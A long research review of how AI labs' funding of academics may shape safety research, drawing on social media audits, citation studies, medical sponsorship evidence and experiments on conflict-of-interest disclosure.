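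Some lessons from social media research probably apply to AI safety. Public records are likely to miss most grants there too, because academics and companies report funding similarly across computing research. Statements that authors have no competing interests are also likely to be unreliable wherever nobody checks them. The audit's percentages are less likely to apply, for several reasons.

Ties may be more common in AI safety than in social media research, since much of the work needs expensive computing or access to models. They may also be more visible, because many safety papers have authors who openly list a lab as their employer. The share of papers with a hidden tie could therefore be smaller even if the share with any tie is larger. The three kinds of tie that Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues searched for did not include compute credits, early access to models or equity, all of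 which matter a great deal in AI.

"Undisclosed" is also harder to define in AI safety. The social media papers appeared in journals that publish competing-interests statements, so the team could compare those statements with the record. ACL keeps authors' declarations confidential, so an auditor could not tell whether an author had hidden a tie or reported it to the organisers. Many safety papers circulate as preprints without any statement.

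NeurIPS would be the best place to start, because it requires authors to publish their funding and competing interests when a paper is accepted. An auditor could sample its safety papers and compare these disclosures with authors' CVs, labs' grant announcements and earlier papers written with lab staff. Reporting money, jobs and collaboration separately would avoid much of the dispute over the social media figures. The auditor would still have to ask authors directly about gifts, credits and shares, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to answer.

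## Whether funded researchers study and find different things

Even a complete list of academics' ties to labs would not show whether the ties affect research. Company money could change which subjects academics study or what they conclude about them. A good referee might spot a slanted conclusion but is unlikely to notice that nobody has studied an awkward question, because each paper submitted may be sound. In social media and AI research, researchers have directly compared the topics that academics with and without company ties study, but the best evidence on conclusions comes from medicine.

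### Topics in social media research

In their 2026 audit, Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the 295 papers into five groups by the references they shared, since papers that cite the same work usually address similar questions. The groups ranged from 31 to 82 papers. About half of the papers had company ties, so if ties had nothing to do with topic, about half of each group should have had them.

The mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis groups fitted that expectation. Ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, which often involved experiments with false news headlines. They were scarce in research on platform dynamics, the area most likely to reveal harms caused by the platforms. This pattern fits O'Connor's complaint about the focus on users, although she also co-wrote the audit.

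Academics' need for data does not easily explain the difference. A researcher can show false headlines to online volunteers without Facebook's help, but a study of Facebook's algorithm usually requires the company's data. If academics formed ties mainly to get data, ties should have been more common in research on platforms. Companies may have refused to help with that research, or academics who wanted to do it may never have asked. The audit's results don't show which explanation is right, and they compare only broad topics, not the questions or findings within each one.

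### Topics in AI safety research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six leading American universities. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, selected from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. It divides credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

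Companies devoted a slightly larger share of their research to safety and reliability than universities did (16 percent compared with 12 percent). Their work focused on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias. Universities also focused on the period before release. Only about 15 to 35 percent of the papers on testing dealt substantively with models in use, and the proportion was similar for companies and universities.

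Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects they considered high-risk once a model is in use. Papers on these subjects made up 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The table converts their counts into rates because the universities published more than twice as many papers.

| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
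|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour, including flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The overall gap comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Most of the papers on medicine and finance were not about safety, so part of the difference may be that universities do more applied work in those fields. Companies published about twice as often as universities on accuracy, a problem customers notice and labs want to fix. On flattery, persuasion and addiction, where a company might have most to hide, companies and universities published at almost the same very low rate.

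Misinformation is the clearest case of a subject that AI companies neglected. In the social media audit, by contrast, company ties were most common in research on misinformation. The topic may be more awkward for AI companies because a social media company can blame its users for sharing false stories, while an AI company has a harder time blaming users when its own model wrote the story.

This study compares researchers by employer rather than by source of funding, so it provides little direct evidence about academics with ties to the labs. A Berkeley professor with a Google grant counts as a university researcher. If such grants draw academics towards the labs' priorities, university and company researchers will look more alike, and the comparison will understate the companies' influence. Strauss and colleagues suggest that ideas, rather than money, have had a similar effect. They argue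 that concern about catastrophic risks from AI shaped research at the labs and then spread to university centres.

### Which papers get attention

A company that favours certain topics will have more effect on a field if other researchers read and cite the work it supports. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined citations to 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences, mainly between 2018 and 2022, using the funders that each paper acknowledged. About 10 percent of the papers acknowledged company money, 51 percent had only public or charitable funding, and the rest named no funder. The company category was broader than the "Big Tech" of the title, since it included any funder that was neither public nor non-profit.

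The typical company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. To see how citing habits changed over time, the researchers devised a "citation preference ratio", which divides a group's share of citations by its share of papers:

citation preference ratio = (citations to the group ÷ all citations) ÷ (papers in the group ÷ all papers)

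By 2021, company-funded papers' share of citations divided by their share of all papers had risen above 1, meaning that researchers cited them more often than their number would suggest. If these papers made up 10 percent of the total and attracted 15 percent of the citations, for example, the ratio would be 1.5.

The study's comparison of high-impact papers is less reliable. It reports that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. These percentages come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. The h-index grows more slowly than the size of a group, so this method favors smaller groups, and the company-funded group was the smallest. The typical citation counts are not affected.

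The study also describes company-funded research as insular, meaning it tends to cite other company-funded research. The share of its citations that went to company-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average share across all three groups. Because that average includes the company-funded group itself, the gap with the other two groups was about 3 points. This difference is small, and the other groups favoured papers from their own group even more strongly. Researchers tend to cite people who work on similar problems with similar methods.

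Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work. Their references were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for papers with other funding and just over 5 for papers with none. The first two differ by about seven weeks, which may only mean that companies fund faster-moving subjects.

The difference in citations is therefore the study's most important result, but it has innocent explanations. Companies release widely used software, such as Meta's PyTorch, and researchers cite the papers that introduced it. Companies may also choose academics who are already prominent.

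In the social media audit, too, papers with ties had about twice the impact of the others on measures including academic citations, news stories and Wikipedia references. Topic probably does not explain this. Papers on misinformation, where ties were most common, received half as many citations each as papers on platform dynamics, where ties were rarest. But there were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation, so the two subjects had similar citation totals, and misinformation received considerably more public attention overall. If company money paid for some of the extra papers, it made the subject more visible by increasing the number of papers about it.

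More prominent authors were also more likely to have ties. Researchers who had written three or more of the audited papers were likely to have a tie, and those who had written six or more almost always did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether companies had made these researchers prominent or had approached them because they were already prominent.

### What medicine shows about results

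Nobody appears to have systematically compared funded and unfunded AI papers on the same question to see which favor the company more. For technology more broadly, the evidence is mainly individual examples. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe a Twitter study of whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts. The company measured the drop in sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. Measuring total sharing would have made the notes look much less effective. Critics selected this example, so it does not show how common the problem is.

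Medical researchers have studied this question for decades. The standard reference is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Lundh, Lisa Bero and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
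|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17–1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19–1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70–0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too, going by the first ratio. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for the studies' conclusions.

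Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of research quality, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A referee using a standard checklist would therefore not have caught the bias. One place to look for it is in the conclusions, since those of sponsored studies were more often unsupported by the studies' own results (last row of the table).

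These ratios do not show that sponsorship changed anyone's results, because drug companies might pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a competitor's drug. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

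Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar patients, doses and lengths, and adjusting for the remaining differences barely changed the result. Most of the effect arose because companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug did well. The effect was smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide.

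Academics' personal financial ties may affect a trial's results separately from who funds it. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* examined 190 papers from 2013 and found that 58 percent of the lead researchers had financial ties to the drug industry. Trials whose authors had conflicts of interest reported more positive results, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials. Such ties are closer than trial funding to the situation of a professor who consults for an AI lab, but the difference in results may arise partly because companies prefer to hire consultants who think well of their products.

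Industry-funded researchers can reach very different conclusions from other researchers when they have more room for interpretation. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* looked at review articles on whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. With only four sponsored reviews, the true difference could be far smaller.

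Industry-sponsored research does not always report more favourable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that industry-sponsored animal tests of these cholesterol-lowering drugs showed smaller benefits. Even so, 18 of 19 studies with industry funding reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 without it. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate animal results, so its interest in favourable results may depend on the stage of the research.

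Medicine also has evidence that funding affects which topics researchers study. Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on how companies influence research agendas, and the University of Sydney (2018) reported that 19 of them showed industry favouring research on products and activities that it could sell. The articles were too varied to yield a single effect size, but in one of Fabbri's own studies, 40 percent of projects sponsored by the food industry concerned lack of exercise and 10 percent concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

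The same article describes how the choice of research question can determine the answer. Most industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its drugs or a different dose of the same drug, so they could not show that a competitor's drug was better.

### Why AI may be different

Funded and unfunded research is unusually easy to compare in medicine because, as *Epistemic Corruption* points out, most trial reports declare who paid, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. AI research has neither advantage. Authors leave out many of their ties, so a comparison would count some funded papers as unfunded and make the two groups look more alike than they are. Two papers on whether a chatbot is safe may also use different models, tests and definitions of safety.

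AI labs also usually fund research differently from drug companies. A drug company typically pays for a trial of its own product and has a say in whether the results are published, while a lab that makes an unrestricted gift does neither. Publication decisions explained most of the effect that Oostrom measured, so gifts may cause less bias than drug company funding does. OpenAI's data programme for economists is closer to drug company funding because OpenAI reviews papers before publication, and research by a lab's own staff is closer still.

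Other differences could make the bias worse in AI research. Few AI researchers register their studies in advance, so they can try several tests and report the most interesting result. Their findings may also be harder to check, because an independent team can recruit patients and repeat a drug trial but cannot obtain a lab's records of what people ask its chatbot unless the lab agrees.

Favourable results are also harder to identify in AI research than in medicine. Wyeth clearly wanted its drug Effexor to work, but a paper showing that a model can help with cyberattacks might either embarrass the lab that built it or advertise the model's abilities. Anyone repeating the medical studies for AI would have to decide which findings suit which lab before looking at who funded the papers. The medical ratios are good evidence that honest-looking research can favour a sponsor, but they are a poor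 estimate of how much AI research favours its sponsors.

### Separating influence from selection

All the comparisons of AI and social media papers cover researchers only after the ties have formed, so they cannot show whether the ties changed researchers' work or whether researchers who already did such work were more likely to form ties. Adding more papers would not help. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero suggested using internal company documents and interviews to learn how bias arises, but few such documents exist for AI.

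A better approach would be to follow the same academics from several years before a tie began to several years after, and compare them with similar colleagues who never had one. It could work as follows:

1. Find academics whose first grant, consulting job or other tie has a known starting date.
2. Match each of them with colleagues in the same field who had similar seniority, topics and publication records before that date.
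3. Remove names and funding statements from the papers, and have people who do not know who was funded rate each paper's topic and how favourable it is to the company.
4. Compare how much each group changed.

The table uses invented figures for the share of papers that are favourable to a lab.

| Group | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics who received a grant | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
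| Matched colleagues | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 15 points | +5 points |

The gap between the two groups was 15 points in the later papers, but 10 of those points existed before any money arrived, so they reflect whom the lab chose to fund. Both groups then became more favourable, perhaps because the lab's models improved. Only the remaining 5 points could be an effect of the grants, so comparing only the later papers could overstate that effect.

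Even that figure could be challenged, because a lab might pick academics who were already becoming more favourable to its products and would have continued to do so without a grant. Checking whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before the grants would help to rule this out. Undisclosed ties would be harder to deal with, since some of the "untied" colleagues would have company money too. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* adds that companies' interests can reach academics who have no direct link to them. If untied colleagues hope for a grant themselves, or follow a research trend that company money started, the comparison would understate any effect.

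Comparing how favourable the papers are would also miss industrial selection, which can bias a field without changing anyone's judgment. To detect it, a researcher would have to measure separately whether funded academics gained more influence than their matched colleagues.

Nobody appears to have tested whether funding from AI labs changes what academics study or find. Solid evidence is scarce in other fields too. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that little research has established whether funding causes scientists to change direction, and that most of it concerns health.

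Chikis and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved permanently from universities to companies with similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Those who joined companies published 65 percent fewer papers a year but obtained many more patents. Changing employers is a much bigger step than accepting a grant, and the study did not assess the papers' content. *The Color of Money* used unexpected changes in federal research budgets to compare public and private funding at 22 universities. Researchers with a larger share of federal money patented less and were less likely to join an established company, while private money had the opposite effect. This suggests that the source of funding can alter researchers' careers, and through them could alter a field.

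*I, Google* (Yue, 2023), the closest study of AI, identified 3,965 researchers who had listed both a university and a company as their employers on the same paper. It compared the papers each of them wrote with company colleagues to those they wrote with university colleagues in the same year. In 2018, for instance, Joelle Pineau, who worked at both McGill University and Facebook, wrote with industry colleagues about how to evaluate a machine learning technique, and with university colleagues about cancer treatment in mice and a smart wheelchair.

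Pineau's papers fit the general pattern. Researchers were more likely to work on computer science, engineering and language processing when they worked with company colleagues, and less likely to work on medicine, biochemistry and physics. The comparison is between papers by the same person in the same year, so the difference can't be explained by companies hiring different kinds of people. This is the best evidence that company involvement changes what AI academics work on.

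Yue also found that selection explained most of the difference in citations. At leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Among papers by the same researcher in the same year, those with company involvement had 12 to 44 percent more citations. The much larger gaps that other studies report between company-funded and other papers may also shrink when the same researcher's papers are compared.

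The study is a limited guide to conflicts of interest. It covers people with company jobs rather than grants, and it does not measure whether their findings favoured the company. A researcher with two jobs might also take commercial ideas to one team and medical ideas to the other, without changing what they work on overall. And if the company job made someone more cautious in their university papers as well, comparing the two sets of papers would not reveal it.

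A better study could start with Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund. The fund had yet to list any recipients in late November 2026, so an outside team could still record what economists in the field had been studying and concluding before the money reached them. The fund alone would probably support too few projects for the team to detect a small effect, so it would help to include recipients of other labs' grants. Unsuccessful applicants would make the best comparison group, but the labs would have to agree to name them.

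## Experiments on what disclosure does

Researchers can randomly assign who is told about a lab's funding but seldom who receives it, so they have tested the effects of disclosure more rigorously than those of funding itself. Nearly all of these disclosure experiments were outside AI. Their participants ranged from students guessing the value of coins to referees at a medical journal.

### Effects on the person who discloses

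A well-known experiment suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue that people do not discount biased advice enough even when they know about the conflict, and that advisers who disclose a conflict may slant their advice further. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

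The researchers asked 147 students to value six jars of coins. Some were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. The researchers paid one group of advisers for accurate guesses by the estimators. They paid two other groups for guesses that were too high, and told the estimators about this incentive for only one of those groups. Advisers also gave a private estimate and earned more if it was accurate.

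| Average per jar | Advisers paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

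Disclosure more than doubled the gap between what advisers with a conflict suggested and what they privately believed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but disclosure had raised the suggestions by $4. These estimators' individual guesses were further from the true figure of $18.16 than those in either of the other groups, although their average was almost exactly right. They also earned less, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

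Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two possible reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate to offset how much they expect people to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect known as moral licensing.

Students knew little about the coins, so Cain and colleagues ran another experiment with 261 people, using houses near the university, which were more familiar. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four houses and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 when they did not have to disclose it and $255,394 when they did. A later replication again found more biased advice with disclosure, but little or no effect on the estimators' accuracy. Across the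 two versions, estimators still earned less money with disclosure.

Academics differ from these advisers in two important ways. A professor with a grant from a lab doesn't earn more each time a reader believes a paper, although one with shares in the lab is closer to the advisers' position. Professors can also usually avoid a conflict by refusing ties to a lab, an option the advisers didn't have.

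*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether advisers' ability to refuse a conflict of interest matters. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while their partners saw only a small corner of it. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser had a financial reason to encourage a high guess. Their advice was too high by an average of 92 dots when they disclosed this conflict and 29 when they did not, a result similar to that of the coin experiment.

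The second experiment, with 101 pairs, let advisers choose between a payment if their partner guessed accurately and a larger possible payment if their partner guessed far too high. The second option created a conflict of interest, and 63 percent of advisers chose it when they would not have to disclose the choice, compared with 33 percent when their partner would find out. As a result, the average advice was 8 dots too high with disclosure and 62 dots too high without it, and more than twice as many partners guessed correctly with disclosure. Refusing the conflict reduced advisers' average earnings, but most who refused gave an ethical reason.

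A third experiment, with 248 university alumni, produced a similar result. Disclosure reduced the share of advisers who accepted the conflict from 39 to 16 percent. When advisers could decide whether to disclose, 23 percent accepted it.

Disclosure helped mainly because fewer advisers took on a conflict. In the second experiment, advisers who accepted one gave biased advice whether or not they disclosed it, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups. If academics respond the same way, public disclosure could discourage some consulting and shareholding. It would probably have less effect on whether they accept computing power or access to models, because some studies are impossible without them. Confidential disclosure, as at ACL, gives authors less reason to worry about how readers will see them.

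Some experiments have found that disclosure makes advisers more honest. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that the effect depended on what people thought the role required. Disclosure tended to increase bias when volunteers played financial advisers, whom people expect to be self-interested, and to reduce it when they played medical advisers. Among real financial and medical professionals, it typically reduced bias. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) cites two other teams, Church and Kuang, and Koch and Schmidt, who also found cases in which disclosure improved advice.

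In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that the encouraging results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The objection is serious for research, where a biased author may sincerely believe the conclusion. But the coin experiment is open to a similar objection, since students playing a one-off game have no professional standards to remember and no career to protect.

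Reputation may not solve the problem either. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment in which advisers with reputations at stake showed little bias until the researchers introduced disclosure. Scientists have both reputations and a professional norm of impartiality, so these studies lead to different predictions about how disclosure would affect them.

### How doctors read funded research

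Experiments have found mixed results on whether doctors take disclosed conflicts of interest into account. For *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues wrote abstracts for trials of three invented drugs. They varied the quality of each trial and whether the abstract named a drug company as the funder, named the NIH or didn't mention funding. Of the 503 internal medicine specialists they approached, 269 took part, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

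In an experiment reported in NEJM, doctors recognised the better trials. But when a drug company had paid for a trial, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. They marked down company-funded trials regardless of quality, which could be unfair to a company that had run an excellent trial. Doing so may still be rational, because the usual quality checks do not catch the bias in sponsored drug trials.

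Other doctors have shown much less scepticism. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding didn't change how reliable or relevant they considered a trial of an invented drug. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or had received company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. The researchers didn't assign those ties at random, so psychiatrists who already trusted the industry may have been more likely to form them. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that this information had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

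Kesselheim's participants knew the experiment was about funding, which may explain some of the difference. Doctors know they are supposed to distrust company-funded research, and seeing several abstracts side by side makes the funder easy to notice. In an earlier experiment where each participant saw only one abstract, a conflict of interest did not affect credibility.

Disclosure can even increase trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that people trusted a blogger more after reading a post that disclosed a conflict, because they took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. Someone who reads that a professor advises OpenAI could likewise conclude, perhaps correctly, that the professor knows a lot about AI.

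In *The burden of disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in six experiments that disclosing a conflict of interest could reduce people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. This pressure should matter less for a journal's readers, who usually never meet the author.

### How much readers should discount

Even a careful reader may not know how much to discount a claim because of a disclosed conflict. Cain's dissertation describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. The researchers first suggested a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted a high answer, some that it came from someone who wanted a low answer, and others that it was random. The suggested figures strongly influenced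 the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

An example with invented numbers shows what a well-informed reader would do. Suppose the reader thinks a model has a 50 percent chance of being safe, then reads one study of it. In this example, lab-funded studies are more likely than independent ones to report that a model is safe, whether it is or not.

| Study | Reports "safe" if the model is safe | Reports "safe" if it is unsafe | Chance the model is safe after a "safe" report | Chance it is unsafe after an "unsafe" report |
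|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Lab-funded | 90% | 40% | 69% | 86% |

The reader should trust the lab-funded study less if it finds the model safe, but more if it finds the model unsafe, since that result goes against the funder's interest. Readers can use a competing-interests statement to choose the right row of the table, but the statement doesn't give the percentages, which nobody has measured for AI research.

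According to ProMarket, Barrios and colleagues tested how much economists and the American public discount papers whose authors might have a conflict of interest. They showed people short descriptions of such papers. Experts in a paper's own field discounted it less than economists from other fields did, and the public discounted it most. Barrios and colleagues suggest that experts find it hard to believe their peers are biased.

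Eben and Monti, the competition lawyers who helped to write ASCOLA's disclosure policy, found the result interesting but were not convinced by the explanation. Monti pointed out that experts may know from earlier work that funding has not swayed an author, or may trust a journal's refereeing. Eben reported being more suspicious of papers in competition law than in other fields, because it is easier there to guess who has not disclosed a tie. The experiment cannot show whether the experts were too trusting or the public too suspicious, because that depends on how biased such papers are.

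If the pattern holds in AI, the people most likely to referee a lab-funded paper would also be the least inclined to discount it. No published experiment appears to have tested how a lab's funding affects trust in AI research. A useful experiment would vary the findings as well as the funder, to test whether readers distrust all company-funded research, even a study that exposes a serious fault in the funding lab's own model.

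### The trial with real referees

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomised trial of disclosure during real refereeing. The trial covered 1,480 papers that the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent to 838 reviewers between 2014 and 2018. The journal normally kept authors' conflict-of-interest declarations from reviewers. For the trial, software decided at random whether each paper's first reviewer would receive them by email, then alternated between reviewers. The editors did not know about the trial.

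The main comparison used 888 papers that each had at least one reviewer who was told about conflicts of interest and at least one who was not. If knowing about conflicts had made reviewers stricter, the informed reviewers should have given lower scores.

| Score out of 5 | Reviewers told | Reviewers not told | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, all papers | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
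| Overall, papers with a declared conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Overall, papers with company funding | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |
| Quality of methods, all papers | 2.88 | 2.80 | 0.08 (−0.00 to 0.16) |
| Conclusions supported by results, all papers | 2.97 | 2.88 | 0.09 (−0.00 to 0.18) |

The scores did not fall. The researchers also asked about five other aspects of quality and concluded that disclosure affected none of them. The only interval that excluded zero was for how accurately the abstract reflected the study, which reviewers who knew about conflicts rated slightly higher.

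The result for company funding is the most relevant to frontier labs but also the least certain, because it is based on only 115 papers. Even so, the largest drop in the confidence interval is 0.24 points, and the journal's editors had previously said that they would typically need a difference of 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper.

Most reviewers who received the declarations remembered seeing them, and reviewers generally considered conflicts of interest important. They also believed they could correct for these conflicts. They gave an average of 3.93 on a five-point scale when asked whether they had known how a disclosure should affect their review, compared with 3.19 when asked whether a typical reviewer would know.

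UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) attributes the finding in its title to a likely lack of clear guidelines. A reviewer who learns that a company paid for a study could recommend rejection, check the methods more closely or ask for another expert, and the journal had not told reviewers which of these to do.

John and colleagues did not analyse the reviewers' written comments, where extra scrutiny might have appeared without a lower score. Of the 221 reviewers who answered when asked about this, 81 percent said the disclosure had not affected what they wrote at all. The trial also involved only one journal, and reviewers in AI may behave differently.

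### The claim in *AI Security Priorities*

The July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* is more optimistic about how disclosure affects reviewers. It justifies RAND's decision to show them the authors' full declaration by citing "research demonstrating" that such information "sharpens their scrutiny of methodology and conclusions". It does not name the research, and none of its 63 references is about peer review.

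John and colleagues tested almost exactly this claim in a trial, and the results did not support it. The experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues comes closer to supporting it, since doctors rated company-funded trials as less rigorous. But those doctors were reading invented abstracts and knew the study was about funding. The evidence supports the narrower claim that some expert readers become more sceptical when an experiment draws their attention to the funder.

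RAND's procedure may still work better than the medical journal's, because reviewers were told what to look for. Three authors worked for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, and two of them owned shares in it. They disclosed that several recommendations could expand the company's market. One of these, for standards on simulated attacks against AI systems, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's researchers had also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the agenda.

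RAND asked reviewers whether the method was biased and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. These questions give reviewers some of the guidance that John and colleagues found lacking, but nobody appears to have tested whether the questions change reviews.

An AI conference could run that test. Anonymous refereeing need not prevent it, because the medical journal sent reviewers the authors' declarations without their names. The conference could send declarations, with identifying details removed, to a random half of its referees and add RAND's questions for some of them. Until someone does this, there is little reason to expect that just showing referees a list of sponsors would change their scores.

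### What others can do with a disclosure

Disclosure is most useful when people can turn to someone without the conflict. Robertson, a law professor at the University of Arizona, found in an experiment that disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when they could also consult unbiased advisers. Similarly, an editor who knows that a referee has shares in a lab can look for one who does not. RAND applies the same safeguard when it chooses reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations, and this does not depend on whether disclosure makes anyone read more critically.

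Disclosures also let outsiders look for patterns that no single reader or referee could see, as medical researchers have done with drug trials. An editor who handles hundreds of papers may notice that those by one company's grant holders tend to share a weakness, and can ask a specialist in research methods to examine the next one.

The people who check disclosures can have conflicts of their own. Bruton and Sacco modelled the reviews that American universities carry out under federal rules, and found that reviewers' assessments tended to reflect their own interests or those of their institution. This is a particular concern when a university owns a stake in the lab that pays its professor, as Michigan does in OpenAI. An outside reviewer would be better in such cases.

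None of these experiments tested whether academics write less biased papers when they have to declare their ties. Sah's results for financial and medical professionals are the best reason to think they might, but those professionals were advising clients. A scientist who sincerely believes a slanted conclusion may declare the tie honestly and still see nothing in the paper to correct.

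## What researchers say about pressure, access and job offers

Academics can describe pressure that no competing-interests statement would reveal, such as when they dropped a project or hoped to get a job. But most of those who have spoken publicly about pressure from AI labs either have refused ties to the companies or campaign on technology policy. Academics with close ties have said less, mostly about the benefits.

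### A survey of researchers without company funding

The most relevant survey is the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*. The coalition, which defends outsiders' freedom to study technology companies, surveyed its own members. Of those who study AI, 72 percent named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. Among the researchers surveyed, 55 percent said their personal safety was getting worse.

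The coalition's announcement does not include the number of members who answered. If 50 AI researchers answered, the 72 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points. With 500, the margin would be about 4 points.

A bigger problem is that the survey largely leaves out the academics whose conflicts of interest are in question, since the coalition describes its members as researchers who take no money from Big Tech. The survey can show what researchers without such funding find difficult, but not whether a grant changes anyone's work. People who join a group that defends independent research may also have faced more obstacles than other academics.

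The transparency figure is still useful because academics who cannot inspect a system from outside have more reason to accept a lab's conditions for access. Researchers told the coalition that companies block access to the parts of their systems where decisions are made, and that even governments using those systems often don't know this.

The coalition says money is the most consistent pressure on independent researchers. It argues that government cuts and philanthropists' fear of political retaliation have left the field to funders with close ties to Silicon Valley. In its view, these funders prefer to support research on remote threats from AI rather than present harms such as disinformation and biased decisions. The announcement gives no figures for this shift, and the coalition has an interest in the argument because it is also seeking donations.

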